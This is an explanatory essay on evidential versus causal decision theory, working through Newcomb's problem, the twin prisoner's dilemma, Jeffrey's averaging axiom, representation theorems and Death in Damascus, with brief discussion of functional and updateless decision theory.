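# Choosing by conditional expected utility: the case for it, and why functional and updateless decision theory were proposed

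## What is conditional expected utility, and where does it disagree with causal reasoning?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose between actions when it is uncertain of their outcomes. Most decision theorists agree that the agent should weight the value of each possible outcome by its probability and take the action with the highest total. They disagree about which probabilities to use. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that the agent should use the probability of each outcome given that it takes the action. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that the agent should take the action whose causal effects are best in expectation, holding fixed whatever the action cannot cause. The two views lead to the same action in most everyday choices, but philosophers have argued for more than fifty years about the cases where they don't.

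### The rule

A credence is an agent's degree of belief in a proposition, from 0 to 1. A utility is a number for how good an outcome is to the agent, and dollars stand in for it in most of the standard examples. Credences also come in a conditional form. P(o | a), read "the probability of o given a", is the agent's credence in o on the supposition that a is true. Probability theory defines it as P(o and a) divided by P(a), provided that P(a) is above zero. The conditional expected utility of an action a is then

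EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

where the sum runs over every outcome o that the action might have. The rule is to choose the a for which this number is largest. Richard Jeffrey gave the classic account of it in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), resting it on an axiom about how desirable a proposition is. A Stanford dissertation of 1984, *Newcomb Decision Problems and Causal Decision Theory*, gives it the name "Principle of Maximizing Conditional Expected Utility".

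An ordinary case shows why the probabilities have to be conditional on the action at all. A student is wondering whether to study for an exam and argues like this: either I'll pass or I won't; if I'm going to pass, studying is a waste of effort; if I'm going to fail, it's a waste of effort too; so I should enjoy myself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* opens with this argument, and the mistake in it is that studying raises the probability of passing. A textbook chapter, *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, puts numbers on the case:

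| | Passes | Fails | Conditional expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studies | utility 1, credence 0.9 | utility −8, credence 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Doesn't study | utility 5, credence 0.2 | utility −2, credence 0.8 | −0.6 |

Not studying looks better in each of the middle columns. But weighting the utilities in each row by their credences and adding them favors studying, because the credence in passing is 0.9 given studying and 0.2 given not studying. A causal decision theorist gets the same answer, since the whole gap between 0.9 and 0.2 comes from the effect of studying on passing.

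But conditional probabilities measure evidence, and evidence doesn't need a causal link. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is a reason to expect heads on the next toss, even though the first toss doesn't affect the second. Suppose that studying had no effect on the exam, and that conscientious people study more and also pass more, for some reason unrelated to studying. The conditional probabilities could still be 0.9 and 0.2. Conditional expected utility would then still favour studying, but a causal decision theorist would tell the student to go out.

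### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the case that made this difference famous. According to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), the philosopher Robert Nozick heard about it at a cocktail party from a mutual friend, the Princeton mathematician David Kruskal. Nozick published it in 1969, and the flood of papers that followed was called "Newcombmania".

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses the following version of Newcomb's problem. An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000. Box B is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes ("two-boxing") or only box B ("one-boxing"). A predictor put the million in box B if and only if she expected the agent to take only that box. She has been right 99% of the time. She has already made her prediction and left, so nothing the agent does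 now will change what is in box B.

Given one-boxing, the agent's credence that box B is full is 0.99. Given two-boxing, it is 0.01. The conditional expected utilities are therefore

One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Two boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

and an agent that follows EDT takes one box. (Yudkowsky and Soares print $999,000 for one-boxing when they work through EDT. That is a slip, and their later calculation for their own theory has the correct $990,000.)

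Conditional expected utility favors one-boxing even if the predictor is much less than 99% accurate. Let q be the agent's credence that the prediction is right, whichever choice it makes. One-boxing is worth q × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth (1 − q) × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so one-boxing is worth more when q exceeds 0.5005. The philosopher David Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, derived this threshold in a slightly more general form, in which the predictor may be better at spotting one-boxers than two-boxers and only the average of the two accuracies matters. Since a predictor barely better than a coin toss is enough at these stakes, the problem can't be dismissed on the ground that nobody could predict choices with 99% accuracy.

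Causal decision theorists calculate expected utility differently. Let p be the agent's credence that box B is full. The choice doesn't affect what is in the box, so they use the same p for both actions. One-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000. Two-boxing is worth p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000, which simplifies to p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is therefore worth $1,000 more, whatever the value of p.

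| Credence that box B is full | Take only box B | Take both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | $990,000 | $991,000 |
| 0.50 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 0.01 | $10,000 | $11,000 |

This table shows where CDT and EDT disagree. An agent that follows CDT compares figures within a row, because its choice cannot move it from one row to another. An agent that follows EDT compares the $990,000 at the top left with the $11,000 at the bottom right, because one-boxing would be evidence that it is in the top row and two-boxing would be evidence that it is in the bottom row.

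The principle behind the constant $1,000 is dominance. One action dominates another if, with the rest of the world held fixed, it is sometimes better and never worse. Two-boxing dominates one-boxing because it is better whether the box is full or empty. Nozick presented the problem as a conflict between dominance and maximising expected utility, both of which had seemed indisputable.

The student's argument against studying was also a dominance argument, and it failed because passing was not independent of studying. Both sides agree that dominance reasoning is sound only when the states of the world (pass or fail, full or empty) are independent of the action. The textbook chapter traces their disagreement to two readings of "independent". Evidential decision theorists mean probabilistic independence, so the action must not change one's credence in the state, while causal decision theorists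 mean that the action must not influence the state. The contents of box B are causally independent of the choice but strongly dependent on it in probability, so a one-boxer thinks two-boxing repeats the student's error. The two-boxer replies that the student was wrong only because studying helps, whereas leaving the $1,000 behind does not.

In an argument that goes back to Nozick, two-boxers imagine a friend who has seen inside box B and can signal which choice would be better for you. She will signal you to take both boxes whether box B is empty or holds the million. Since you know her advice before she gives it, it seems you should act on it even if there is no friend. I find it hard to say what is wrong with this argument taken by itself.

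A one-boxer might concede this but point out that people who follow the friend's advice nearly always open an empty box. Nozick found that his acquaintances were divided almost evenly over the problem, and that many on each side thought the other side was silly. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 39.0% chose both boxes and 31.2% chose one.

### Conditioning and intervening

Both calculations can start from the same beliefs, but they differ in how the agent changes those beliefs when it supposes that it takes some action. A graph with a node for each relevant fact and an arrow from each cause to its effects makes the difference exact. In Yudkowsky and Soares's graph of Newcomb's problem, the top node is the agent's predisposition, meaning its settled tendency to take one box or two. Arrows run from the predisposition to the act and to the prediction, and another runs from the prediction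 to the contents of box B. The act and the contents of box B each have an arrow to the outcome, which fixes the payoff. No arrow runs from the act to the contents of box B.

Suppose the agent starts with credence 0.5 in each predisposition, and so 0.5 that the box is full. Conditioning on one-boxing means treating it as evidence. The agent reasons that if it one-boxes, it had the one-boxing predisposition all along, so the predictor probably saw it and the box is probably full. This inference runs against the causal arrow, from act to predisposition, and then along the causal path from predisposition to box. It raises the agent's credence in a full box to 0.99.

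An intervention sets a variable by hand and changes only what depends on it. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed the formal treatment, in which intervening to take one box is written do(Act = one box). The agent cuts the arrow that runs into the act, so the act is no longer evidence about the predisposition. It then follows the arrows leading out of the act and recomputes whatever they reach, which here is only the outcome and the payoff. The essay *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory* describes the same operation in programming terms, as replacing the action node with a function that always returns one answer and then recalculating the payoff. The contents of Box B do not causally depend on the act, so the agent's credence that it is full stays at 0.5. The agent therefore uses the middle row of the table and compares $500,000 with $501,000.

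With E for expected value, the two theories are

EDT: choose the a that maximises E[U | Act = a]

CDT: choose the a that maximises E[U | do(Act = a)]

If the agent has observed something relevant, both formulas also condition on that observation. The two expectations are equal whenever things are correlated with the act only because the act causes them, as in the student's case. Philosophers call a decision Newcomb-like when something the agent cares about is correlated with the act without being an effect of it.

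The two operations correspond to two ways of supposing something in ordinary language. The textbook chapter's example is the hypothesis that Nazi Germany built nuclear weapons in 1944. CDT corresponds to asking what would have happened if it had, and we imagine Hitler using them and perhaps winning the war. When we ask instead what to conclude if Germany in fact did build them, which corresponds to conditioning, we still know that nobody used them, so we infer that something, perhaps sabotage, prevented their use.

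The causal theory grew out of this distinction. In 1972 Robert Stalnaker suggested in a letter to Lewis that one should replace the conditional probability of a state given an act with the probability of the conditional "if I were to do this, that state would obtain". Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, developed the proposal and brought it to the public. They separated an act's value as news from its efficacy in getting the agent what it wants, and argued that a rational choice goes by efficacy. Lewis later offered a version without such conditionals. He considered each complete hypothesis K about how the things the agent cares about depend causally on its present acts, and defined

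EU(a) = Σ P(K) × U(K and a)

In Newcomb's problem, the two hypotheses are "the box is full whatever I do", with probability p, and "the box is empty whatever I do", with probability 1 − p, so the formula gives the same sum as before.

Lewis wrote in *Causal decision theory* (1988), a reprint of his 1981 paper, that Jeffrey's theory was simple and elegant but went wrong in Newcomb problems by commending "an irrational policy of managing the news". That simplicity is an advantage, because an agent that follows EDT needs only its credences and utilities. An agent that follows CDT also needs a view about what causes what, and philosophers have long disputed the nature of causation, with Bertrand Russell wanting to strike the word "cause" from philosophy altogether.

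### The prisoner's dilemma between twins

A prisoner's dilemma between psychological twins produces the same conflict as Newcomb's problem, without a predictor. The twins know that they reason in the same way from the same considerations. They are in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. If both defect, each gets $1,000. If one defects while the other cooperates, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing.

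Defecting dominates cooperating because it earns an agent an extra $1,000 whatever her twin does. The twins cannot communicate, so neither one's choice can affect the other's. An agent that follows CDT therefore defects. Her twin defects for the same reason, and each leaves with $1,000. An agent that follows EDT treats her own cooperation as nearly conclusive evidence that her twin cooperates too. She expects about $1,000,000 from cooperating and about $1,000 from defecting, so she cooperates.

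The payoffs match those of Newcomb's problem, and Lewis argued that the two problems are the same. In each, the agent can take or leave a thousand dollars, and may also receive a million that its choice cannot affect. In Newcomb's problem, the agent receives the million if the predictor foresees that it will leave the thousand. A good way to predict this would be to put a replica of the agent in the same situation and watch what it does. The million only has to depend on the replica's choice, even if nobody uses that choice to make a prediction. The most readily available replica is another person in the same position, such as a fellow prisoner. She is probably a poor replica, but even a poor replica can be reliable enough to exceed the threshold of 0.5005.

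The textbook chapter's version uses prison terms and a partner who is merely similar to the agent. If both confess, each serves five years; if both stay silent, each serves one; if only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves eight. An agent 80% confident that her partner will choose as she does expects 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 0 = 4 years given that she confesses, and 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 8 = 2.4 years given that she stays silent. EDT therefore recommends staying silent, but CDT recommends confessing, because that shortens her sentence whatever her partner does. Lewis would have taken the thousand in Newcomb's problem and defected against even a perfect twin. He argued that consistency requires the same answer in both problems, and that the question can't be dismissed as science fiction because prisoner's dilemmas are "deplorably common in real life".

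### Puzzles for both theories

Two more recent proposals are meant to improve on EDT and CDT. Under functional decision theory (FDT), one should choose as if setting the output of one's decision function wherever that function is computed or predicted. Under updateless decision theory (UDT), one should follow the policy that is best according to the credences one held before observing anything, where a policy is a rule assigning an action to each possible observation. Defenders of these theories were considering a wider set of cases than Newcomb's original problem.

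Some of these puzzles are awkward for EDT in particular. In the smoking lesion problem, a hidden condition causes both a love of smoking and cancer, and an agent that conditions on its own action seems bound to give up a harmless pleasure. Conditional expected utility is also undefined for any action the agent is certain it will not take, because conditional probability is defined only when the condition has nonzero probability. Other puzzles concern agents that may be one of several copies and cannot tell which.

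EDT and CDT can both do badly when an agent observes the result of a prediction before it chooses. If both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, an agent that follows either theory will take both when it sees the million, so a good predictor will rarely put the million there. The problem known as Parfit's hitchhiker, after the philosopher Derek Parfit, has the same structure. A driver finds an agent dying in the desert and offers a lift to the city in return for $1,000 on arrival. She cannot enforce the bargain, but she can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Once in the city, an agent that follows EDT or CDT sees nothing to gain by paying. Because the agent already knows this in the desert, it cannot honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves it there.

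## Why think conditional expected utility is the right quantity to maximise?

The fullest argument for maximising conditional expected utility starts from how much an agent should welcome a piece of news. Jeffrey assigned a desirability to every proposition, and he treated an act as a proposition that the agent can make true. *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision* (Joyce 2000) explains the underlying preferences by saying that an agent ranks X above Y if, all things considered, she would rather learn that X is true than learn that Y is. Three shorter arguments support the same rule. Causal decision theorists give the same reply to all of them, that an act can be good news without being worth choosing.

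### Jeffrey's averaging axiom

Suppose someone with a raffle ticket hears that she has won either $90 or $30, but not which. Beforehand her credence was 0.2 that the ticket would win $90 and 0.1 that it would win $30. The news is better than "you won $30" and worse than "you won $90". It should also be worth more than the midpoint of $60, because she thinks the larger prize twice as likely. The weighted average is (0.2 × $90 + 0.1 × $30) / 0.3 = $70. Jeffrey's axiom applies the same averaging to any two incompatible propositions A and B, provided that at least one has nonzero credence:

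U(A or B) = [P(A) × U(A) + P(B) × U(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

The argument from this axiom to the rule has three premises.

1. Acts have desirabilities in the same sense as other propositions.
2. A rational agent's desirabilities obey the averaging axiom.
3. A rational agent takes the most desirable act open to her.

It follows that a rational agent takes the act with the highest conditional expected utility. To see why, take any list of states of which exactly one obtains. If the agent does A, then she does A in exactly one of those states, so A amounts to "A and the first state, or A and the second state", and so on through the list. These alternatives are incompatible, so the axiom applies repeatedly and gives

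U(A) = Σ U(A and S) × P(A and S) / P(A) = Σ U(A and S) × P(S | A)

If the states are fine-grained enough that each one, together with A, settles everything the agent cares about, then U(A and S) is the utility of the resulting outcome, and the sum is the conditional expected utility of A.

In the example of the student deciding whether to study, her credence that she will study cancels out of the calculation, as long as it is above zero. Suppose it is 0.5. Her credence that she studies and passes is then 0.45, and her credence that she studies and fails is 0.05. The desirability of studying is (0.45 × 1 + 0.05 × −8) / 0.5 = 0.1, as in the earlier table. If her credence that she will study were only 0.1, the calculation would be (0.09 × 1 + 0.01 × −8) / 0.1, which is also 0.1.

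The answer also doesn't depend on how she divides up the possibilities. Instead of "pass" and "fail", she could use "the exam is hard" and "the exam is easy", each with credence 0.5 whatever she does. Suppose if she studies, she has a 0.8 chance of passing a hard exam and is sure to pass an easy one. If she doesn't study, she has a 0.1 chance of passing a hard exam and a 0.3 chance of passing an easy one. Her overall chance of passing is still 0.9 if she studies and 0.2 if she doesn't. Each cell below holds an average over passing and failing, but the final column is the same as before.

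| | Hard exam | Easy exam | Desirability of the act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studies | −0.8 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Doesn't study | −1.3 | 0.1 | −0.6 |

Philosophers call this property partition invariance, and some well-known theories lack it. The statistician Leonard Savage's rule weights the outcome of an act in each state by the credence in that state, without conditioning on the act. If the states are "pass" and "fail", the rule favours not studying, which is the student's mistake. It gives the correct values, 0.1 for studying and −0.6 for not studying, if the states are "passes either way" (0.2), "passes only if she studies" (0.7) and "fails either way" (0.1). She can't apply the rule at all with "hard" and "easy", because studying for a hard exam has no single outcome. Joyce argues that people rarely have a list of states detailed enough for the act and the state together to settle everything they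 care about. He concludes that any reasonable theory of choice must be partition invariant.

That is a good argument for Jeffrey's account of desirability, but causal decision theorists can accept that account, including the derivation and the arithmetic. They deny that a rational agent always takes the most desirable act. A two-boxer in Newcomb's problem agrees that she would be far happier to learn that she had taken one box, and she accepts $990,000 and $11,000 as the *news values* of one-boxing and two-boxing. But she thinks she should be guided by an act's *choice value*, which is how much good the act would bring about. Her view implies that rational agents sometimes choose a less desirable act over a more desirable one, and *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* grants that the evidential account looks more plausible on its face.

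The same chapter has a good argument on the causal side. Rescuers don't know which of two shafts a group of miners is in. The best act in light of all the facts is to block the shaft with the miners in it, but given what the rescuers know, they should arguably block neither. They need expected utility because they don't know which act is best in light of all the facts. In Newcomb's problem the agent does know, because two-boxing pays $1,000 more whatever is in the box, so it is unclear why she should go by an average that favours one-boxing. An evidential decision theorist can answer that "best in light of all the facts" already involves holding the contents of the box fixed while varying the act, which is the causal way of comparing acts. I think that answer is right, but it only shows that the miners argument isn't neutral, not that the evidential comparison is better.

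Lewis made the complaint about news when he wrote that EDT "commends the ostrich as rational". *EDT and the Ostrich* accepts the charge but denies that Newcomb's problem proves it. Other theories, including FDT, also favour one-boxing, and whatever their faults, they don't tell the agent to hide from bad news.

### Doing without causes

A second argument appeals to economy.

1. Of two theories of rational choice that are otherwise equally good, the better one relies on fewer and clearer notions.
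2. EDT does without the notion of causal influence, which is hard to make precise.
3. A theory of rational choice can give the right answers without that notion.

If all three are true, EDT is the better theory. EDT is clearer than causal decision theory because an agent can check from her credences alone whether a state is probabilistically independent of an act. She can't use a simple formula in those credences to work out what would happen if she acted otherwise, since that depends on the laws of nature and on many particular facts. Causal decision theorists have also defined expected utility in several ways that may not be equivalent.

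But causal decision theorists deny that a theory of rational choice can do without causation. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes their position, an account of rational choice must use causality to pick out the considerations that make a choice rational. If two-boxing is the right choice, EDT is simpler only because it leaves out causal facts that matter to the choice.

Simplicity alone does not establish the rule, since Jeffrey, who tried to keep causation out of it, still needed further arguments to deal with Newcomb problems. Joyce, in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, recounts that Jeffrey first tried ratificationism, which says that one should choose an act that still looks best supposing one has decided on it. Jeffrey later found this problematic. Joyce thinks his worries were not compelling, but that ratificationist arguments, where they are valid, implicitly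 rely on CDT. In later work Jeffrey argued instead that Newcomb problems are not decisions at all.

### Choosing by what one should expect

The researcher Paul Christiano defended the rule in a blog post, *EDT vs CDT* (2018). In *Can you control the past?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith cites Christiano's "simple argument for EDT" to support the claim that an agent should choose by the utility she should actually expect given each action.

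1. Whichever action the agent takes, the outcomes she should then expect are those given by her credences conditional on taking it.
2. In choosing between two actions she is therefore choosing between two such forecasts.
3. She should choose the action whose forecast has the higher expected utility.

Another argument, which doesn't appeal to desirability or news, is that a causal calculation can assign an act a payoff the agent wouldn't expect if she chose it. Take a two-boxer who is 99% confident that box B is empty. Her causal calculation gives $10,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing. If she takes both boxes, she should indeed expect about $11,000. But if she took only box B, she would conclude that the predictor had probably foreseen it, and she would expect $990,000 rather than $10,000. Carlsmith calls figures like that $10,000 "expected utilities that you shouldn't actually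 expect" and finds it rather silly to choose by them.

A causal decision theorist can reply that the $10,000 was meant as the amount she would get by leaving the thousand behind, given what she now believes about the box, and not as a forecast. People make this kind of judgment whenever they consider what a choice would change, and nobody thinks they are confused about what to expect.

The causal decision theorist can also object to the second premise. The agent will end up with one of two forecasts, but that doesn't mean she chooses between them as she would between two lotteries. When she picks a lottery, her choice determines which odds she faces, whereas in Newcomb's problem the box was filled or left empty yesterday and her choice only reveals which. So the argument assumes that an agent can choose between things she can't cause. The causal decision theorist does have to explain, in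 response to the argument, why a figure nobody would believe should count in a decision, but she has an explanation. In a second post, Christiano discusses a separate difficulty, about conditioning on actions that an agent can't take.

### Deterministic twins

Carlsmith's main example, a purer version of the prisoner's dilemma between twins, is meant to show that agents do have this wider kind of choice. The agent is a deterministic AI system that wants money only for itself. Someone makes a perfect copy of it, moves the copy far away and exposes both to identical inputs. Each can either send the other $1,000,000 or take $1,000 for itself. They are too far apart for any signal to pass between them before both have chosen, so neither can causally affect the other's choice.

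CDT recommends defecting, which here means taking the thousand, for the same reason as with the psychological twins. Carlsmith thinks defecting here is "totally crazy", and his reasons amount to this:

1. Barring a malfunction, the two copies must make the same choice.
2. So the only possible results are that both receive $1,000,000 or that both receive $1,000.
3. An agent shouldn't choose on the basis of combinations that it knows to be impossible.

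The agent should therefore compare a million with a thousand, and cooperate. Carlsmith illustrates the link by giving each copy a whiteboard. If the agent wants words to appear on the distant board, it only has to write them on its own. It couldn't make the two boards differ if someone offered it ten million dollars to do so. The argument "Even if he cooperates, I'd do better to defect" relies on a case that can't arise.

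Carlsmith extends the point to the past. Suppose the copying took place on Monday and the choice is on Friday. The Monday state, together with the program and Friday's inputs, already determines what the agent and its copy will do. The agent can't make that fact one thing on Monday and another on Friday. But if it cooperates on Friday, it was always true that the Monday state would lead to cooperation. Anyone who ran an untouched backup from Monday with the same inputs would see the same choice. Carlsmith relies on compatibilism, the view that an agent can choose freely even if earlier events determine its choice. If the agent is free to cooperate or defect, and each choice is compatible with only one answer about what the Monday state would lead to, then in some sense the agent is free to choose that answer.

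The causal decision theorist can say again that cooperation is merely good news, but this is harder to believe here, because no predictor is rewarding irrational people and the agent isn't being asked to honour an earlier commitment. She would do better to question the ban on impossible combinations. In a deterministic world, the past and the laws allow only one of an agent's options, even when it is choosing a sandwich. To consider any other option, the agent has to imagine either a different past or a small break in the laws. CDT holds the past fixed and allows the break, which is how we normally think about what would have happened. If allowing the break were always illegitimate, we would also have to doubt ordinary reasoning about consequences.

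That defence explains the causal calculation, but I don't think it makes defection attractive. In the sandwich case, the small break affects nothing else the agent cares about. In the twins case, it separates two choices that the agent knows will match, and the recommendation to defect comes entirely from that separation. In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment holds that an agent should evaluate an option on the assumption that it is compatible with whatever facts the decision doesn't causally affect. When the agent assumes that those facts determine its action, it should use EDT. Kment still thinks that Newcomb cases support CDT, so one can cooperate with a perfect copy without accepting conditional expected utility as a general rule.

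Carlsmith thinks the correlation between the copies' choices should still affect the decision even if the copying is slightly flawed, or if one copy wears a red hat and the other a blue one. If their choices match 90% of the time, the conditional expected payoff is $900,000 for cooperating and $101,000 for defecting, so maximising it still means cooperating. But one copy can now cooperate while the other defects, so the argument from impossibility no longer applies. Extending the case from perfect twins to imperfect ones, or to a predictor who is right 99% of the time, requires the further claim that a strong correlation should count nearly as much as a necessary one. Many people will find that claim natural, but a two-boxer has no reason to accept it.

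### One account of value, two ways of supposing an act

For a long time EDT also seemed to have a mathematical advantage. A representation theorem proves that any agent whose preferences, and sometimes beliefs, meet certain conditions ranks things as if by some expected utility. Ethan Bolker proved one for Jeffrey's theory in 1966. Causal decision theorists had borrowed theorems from elsewhere, with awkward results. One required an act that the agent would rather perform if an asteroid were about to destroy all life than if the world were about to enjoy a thousand years of peace.

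Joyce (1999), in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, removed the advantage by proving one theorem for both theories. He left open how the agent supposes that something is true. Write P(o ‖ a) for her credence in outcome o on the supposition that she does a, where the double bar could stand for conditioning or for some causal kind of supposition. Joyce requires only that these credences obey the laws of probability, that a is certain on the supposition of a, and that P(o ‖ a) is never lower than P(o and a). The value of an act on the supposition that the agent performs it is then

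V(a) = Σ P(o ‖ a) × U(o)

This becomes the evidential formula under conditioning and the causal formula under causal supposition. Both calculations use the same outcomes and utilities, because under one of Joyce's axioms a supposition cannot change how much the agent values a fully specified outcome.

Joyce holds that all value is news value. Under any one supposition, a rational agent's desires obey Jeffrey's averaging axiom, whichever decision theory she follows. A causal decision theorist's "choice value" is therefore also a news value, calculated after supposing the act causally. The two sides differ about the standpoint from which to evaluate an act. Joyce thinks Jeffrey's theory fails as a guide to choice, but he still regards its account of belief and desire as indispensable to CDT.

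Joyce also addresses a weakness in Bolker's theorem, which usually can't recover an agent's credences from her preferences. For example, one person might give a bet a 0.5 chance of winning and value winning at 1 and losing at −1, while another gives it a 0.75 chance and values winning at 1 and losing at −3. The bet's expected value is zero for both, so both prefer winning to not knowing the result, and not knowing to losing. Joyce argues that theories that avoid this ambiguity do so only by making implausible assumptions about the agent's preferences. He adds separate axioms for how confident she is in one proposition compared with another, which are enough to fix her credences. He also doesn't think beliefs should have to be readable from desires, since a Buddhist who had extinguished every desire could still think some events unlikely.

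None of these theorems can show which way of supposing an act is correct. Joyce's result yields EDT if one adds an axiom that makes supposition the same as conditioning, and CDT if one adds axioms that make it track the agent's causal beliefs, so the dispute is over which to add. Meacham and Weisberg (2011) argue in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory* that such theorems can't justify maximising expected utility at all. A one-boxer and a two-boxer can both satisfy every axiom that the theories share, so anyone who thinks one of them irrational needs a reason beyond those axioms, such as the observation that one-boxers tend to get rich.

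## Do agents who act on conditional expectations end up better off?

One-boxers usually leave Newcomb's problem with $1,000,000, and two-boxers usually leave with $1,000. The argument that two-boxing is therefore a mistake is known as "Why ain'cha rich?" Causal decision theorists accept the figures but deny that the payoffs show who chose well. Critics have responded with cases in which an agent that follows causal decision theory hands over money it could have kept.

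### The argument from riches

Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, quotes a version of the argument from the philosophers Arif Ahmed and Huw Price. In outline it runs:

1. On average, one-boxing pays more than two-boxing.
2. Everyone can see this before choosing.
3. So anyone who follows CDT in Newcomb's problem knowingly takes the option that does worse on average.
4. It is irrational to do that.

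Nobody disputes that one-boxers average $990,000 and two-boxers $11,000, but causal decision theorists deny that this makes one-boxing rational. Among people who faced the same box, whether full or empty, two-boxers left with $1,000 more than one-boxers. Two-boxers average less only because the predictor gave nearly all of them an empty box. A two-boxer who found it empty can therefore say that she never had a chance at the million. Joyce says that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality. *On Functional Decision Theory* likewise argues that taking both boxes is rational, even though almost everyone who irrationally takes one ends up with a million.

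Yudkowsky and Soares agree that a problem can reward people for following a bad theory. For example, a predictor might enrich only people who always pick the option that comes first alphabetically. But we know from other cases that the alphabetical rule is bad, whereas the rationality of one-boxing is in dispute, so saying that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality assumes the answer. They add that the alphabet predictor pays people for how they decide, while Newcomb's predictor pays them for what she expects them to do, however they arrive at it.

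Yudkowsky and Soares therefore call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what the agent does in that problem. Newcomb's problem is fair by this standard. A problem is unfair if a mind reader pays people for following EDT, or pays them now for what they would do in some other problem. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT seems to do at least as well as its rivals in every fair problem.

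Yudkowsky and Soares also admit that they cannot define a fair problem exactly. Suppose someone keeps a copy of an agent that follows FDT and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The punishment depends only on the action, yet the FDT agent always loses and other agents may not. Intuitively, an agent that follows CDT should face a copy of itself instead, but Yudkowsky and Soares don't know how to translate problems this way in general, or whether a matching problem always exists. A two-boxer has the more basic objection that the predictor filled the box by looking at what the agent was like yesterday, so the outcome depends on a forecast of her behaviour as well as on her behaviour. People who treat the forecast and the behaviour as the same thing probably already favour one-boxing.

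Weatherson objects that the argument from riches can also count against EDT. In his example, the player sees how a fair coin lands, then announces "Up" or "Down". A predictor has correctly foreseen what she would say on heads and what she would say on tails, but hasn't seen the coin. After hearing her announcement, the predictor guesses how the coin landed. The player's payoffs are as follows.

| Coin | Announcement | Predictor guesses heads | Predictor guesses tails |
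|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads | Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails | Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails | Down | 0 | 44 |

On heads, everyone should say "Up". On tails, an agent who follows EDT says "Down". The predictor will have foreseen this, so he guesses tails and she gets 44. If she were the kind of player who says "Up" on tails as well, he would learn nothing from her announcement and guess at random, and she would average 34 on tails. But because she says "Down" on tails, he can infer heads when she says "Up", and she then gets only 40. Her overall average is 42. A player who always says "Up", as Dmitri Gallow's version of CDT recommends, averages 127.

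Weatherson concludes that EDT's defenders can't consistently use the argument from riches, not that EDT is false. EDT would come out ahead if the 400 in the table were below 60, but that number doesn't affect what either theory recommends on tails, the only place where they disagree. Ian Wells had earlier described a case in which EDT does worse than every version of CDT. Ahmed replied that the comparison was unequal, because the two agents begin with different beliefs about their own later choices. Weatherson points out that the agents in Newcomb's problem also begin with different beliefs, since the one-boxer expects a full box and the two-boxer an empty one. That seems right, and it weakens the original argument more than it weakens Wells's case. Yudkowsky and Soares can accept all of this, since they too think that EDT loses money in fair problems, for instance by paying blackmailers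 who send it good news.

### Death in Damascus

Gibbard and Harper made a second case famous. An agent in Damascus meets Death, who tells her he is coming for her tomorrow. He will go to the city listed in his appointment book, which is based on a perfect prediction of where she will be. She can stay or flee to Aleppo. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, fleeing costs $1,000 and she values survival at $1,000,000.

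Given that she stays, Death will be in Damascus, and she gets nothing. Given that she flees, he will be in Aleppo, and she dies $1,000 poorer. EDT therefore recommends staying, and so does FDT. An agent that follows CDT treats Death's location as fixed. Let s be her credence that she will stay, which is also her credence that Death will be in Damascus. Then

Staying is worth (1 − s) × $1,000,000

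Fleeing is worth s × $1,000,000 − $1,000

If she is 90% confident that she will stay, staying is worth $100,000 and fleeing $899,000. But once she decides to flee, she should expect to find Death in Aleppo, so staying looks better. Whichever city she leans towards, the other has the higher expected value.

Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, describe how Joyce deals with this. He thinks it premature to act on the first calculation. The discovery that fleeing looks better is itself evidence that she will flee, and so that Death will be in Aleppo. She should adjust her credences a little, calculate again, and carry on until the results stop giving her new information. That happens when the two options are worth the same:

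(1 − s) × $1,000,000 = s × $1,000,000 − $1,000

s = 1,001,000 / 2,000,000 = 0.5005

So she ends up 50.05% confident that she will stay and 49.95% confident that she will flee. At that point she calculates that each option is worth $499,500.

Causal decision theorists disagree about what she should do. Joyce says that she may go to either city. Frank Arntzenius holds that CDT only tells her what to believe at the end of deliberation, and doesn't settle which act is rational. Levinstein and Soares object that a decision theory ought to guide action. They also consider allowing her mixed acts, such as tossing a mental coin with a 50.05% chance of "stay". This only helps if Death can't foresee the toss, in which case he is no longer a perfect predictor. They therefore assume that the coin looks random to her but not to him. She then flees about half the time, at a cost of $1,000, and dies whether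 or not she flees.

Ahmed's variation makes the recommendation look worse. Suppose someone offers her a truly random coin for $1. Death can foresee whether she will buy it but not how it will land, so if she lets it decide where she goes, she has a 50% chance of living. She also has a 50% chance of paying for the journey. The coin is worth

0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 − $1 = $499,499

An agent who follows EDT buys the coin because she is certain to die without it. An agent who follows CDT turns it down, because she already values staying and fleeing at $499,500 each, the same as the toss before its one-dollar price. (Yudkowsky and Soares print $500,500 for the toss before the price, but their own figures give $499,500.) Stopping deliberation early doesn't help her, because with any other credences one of the two cities looks better than $499,500.

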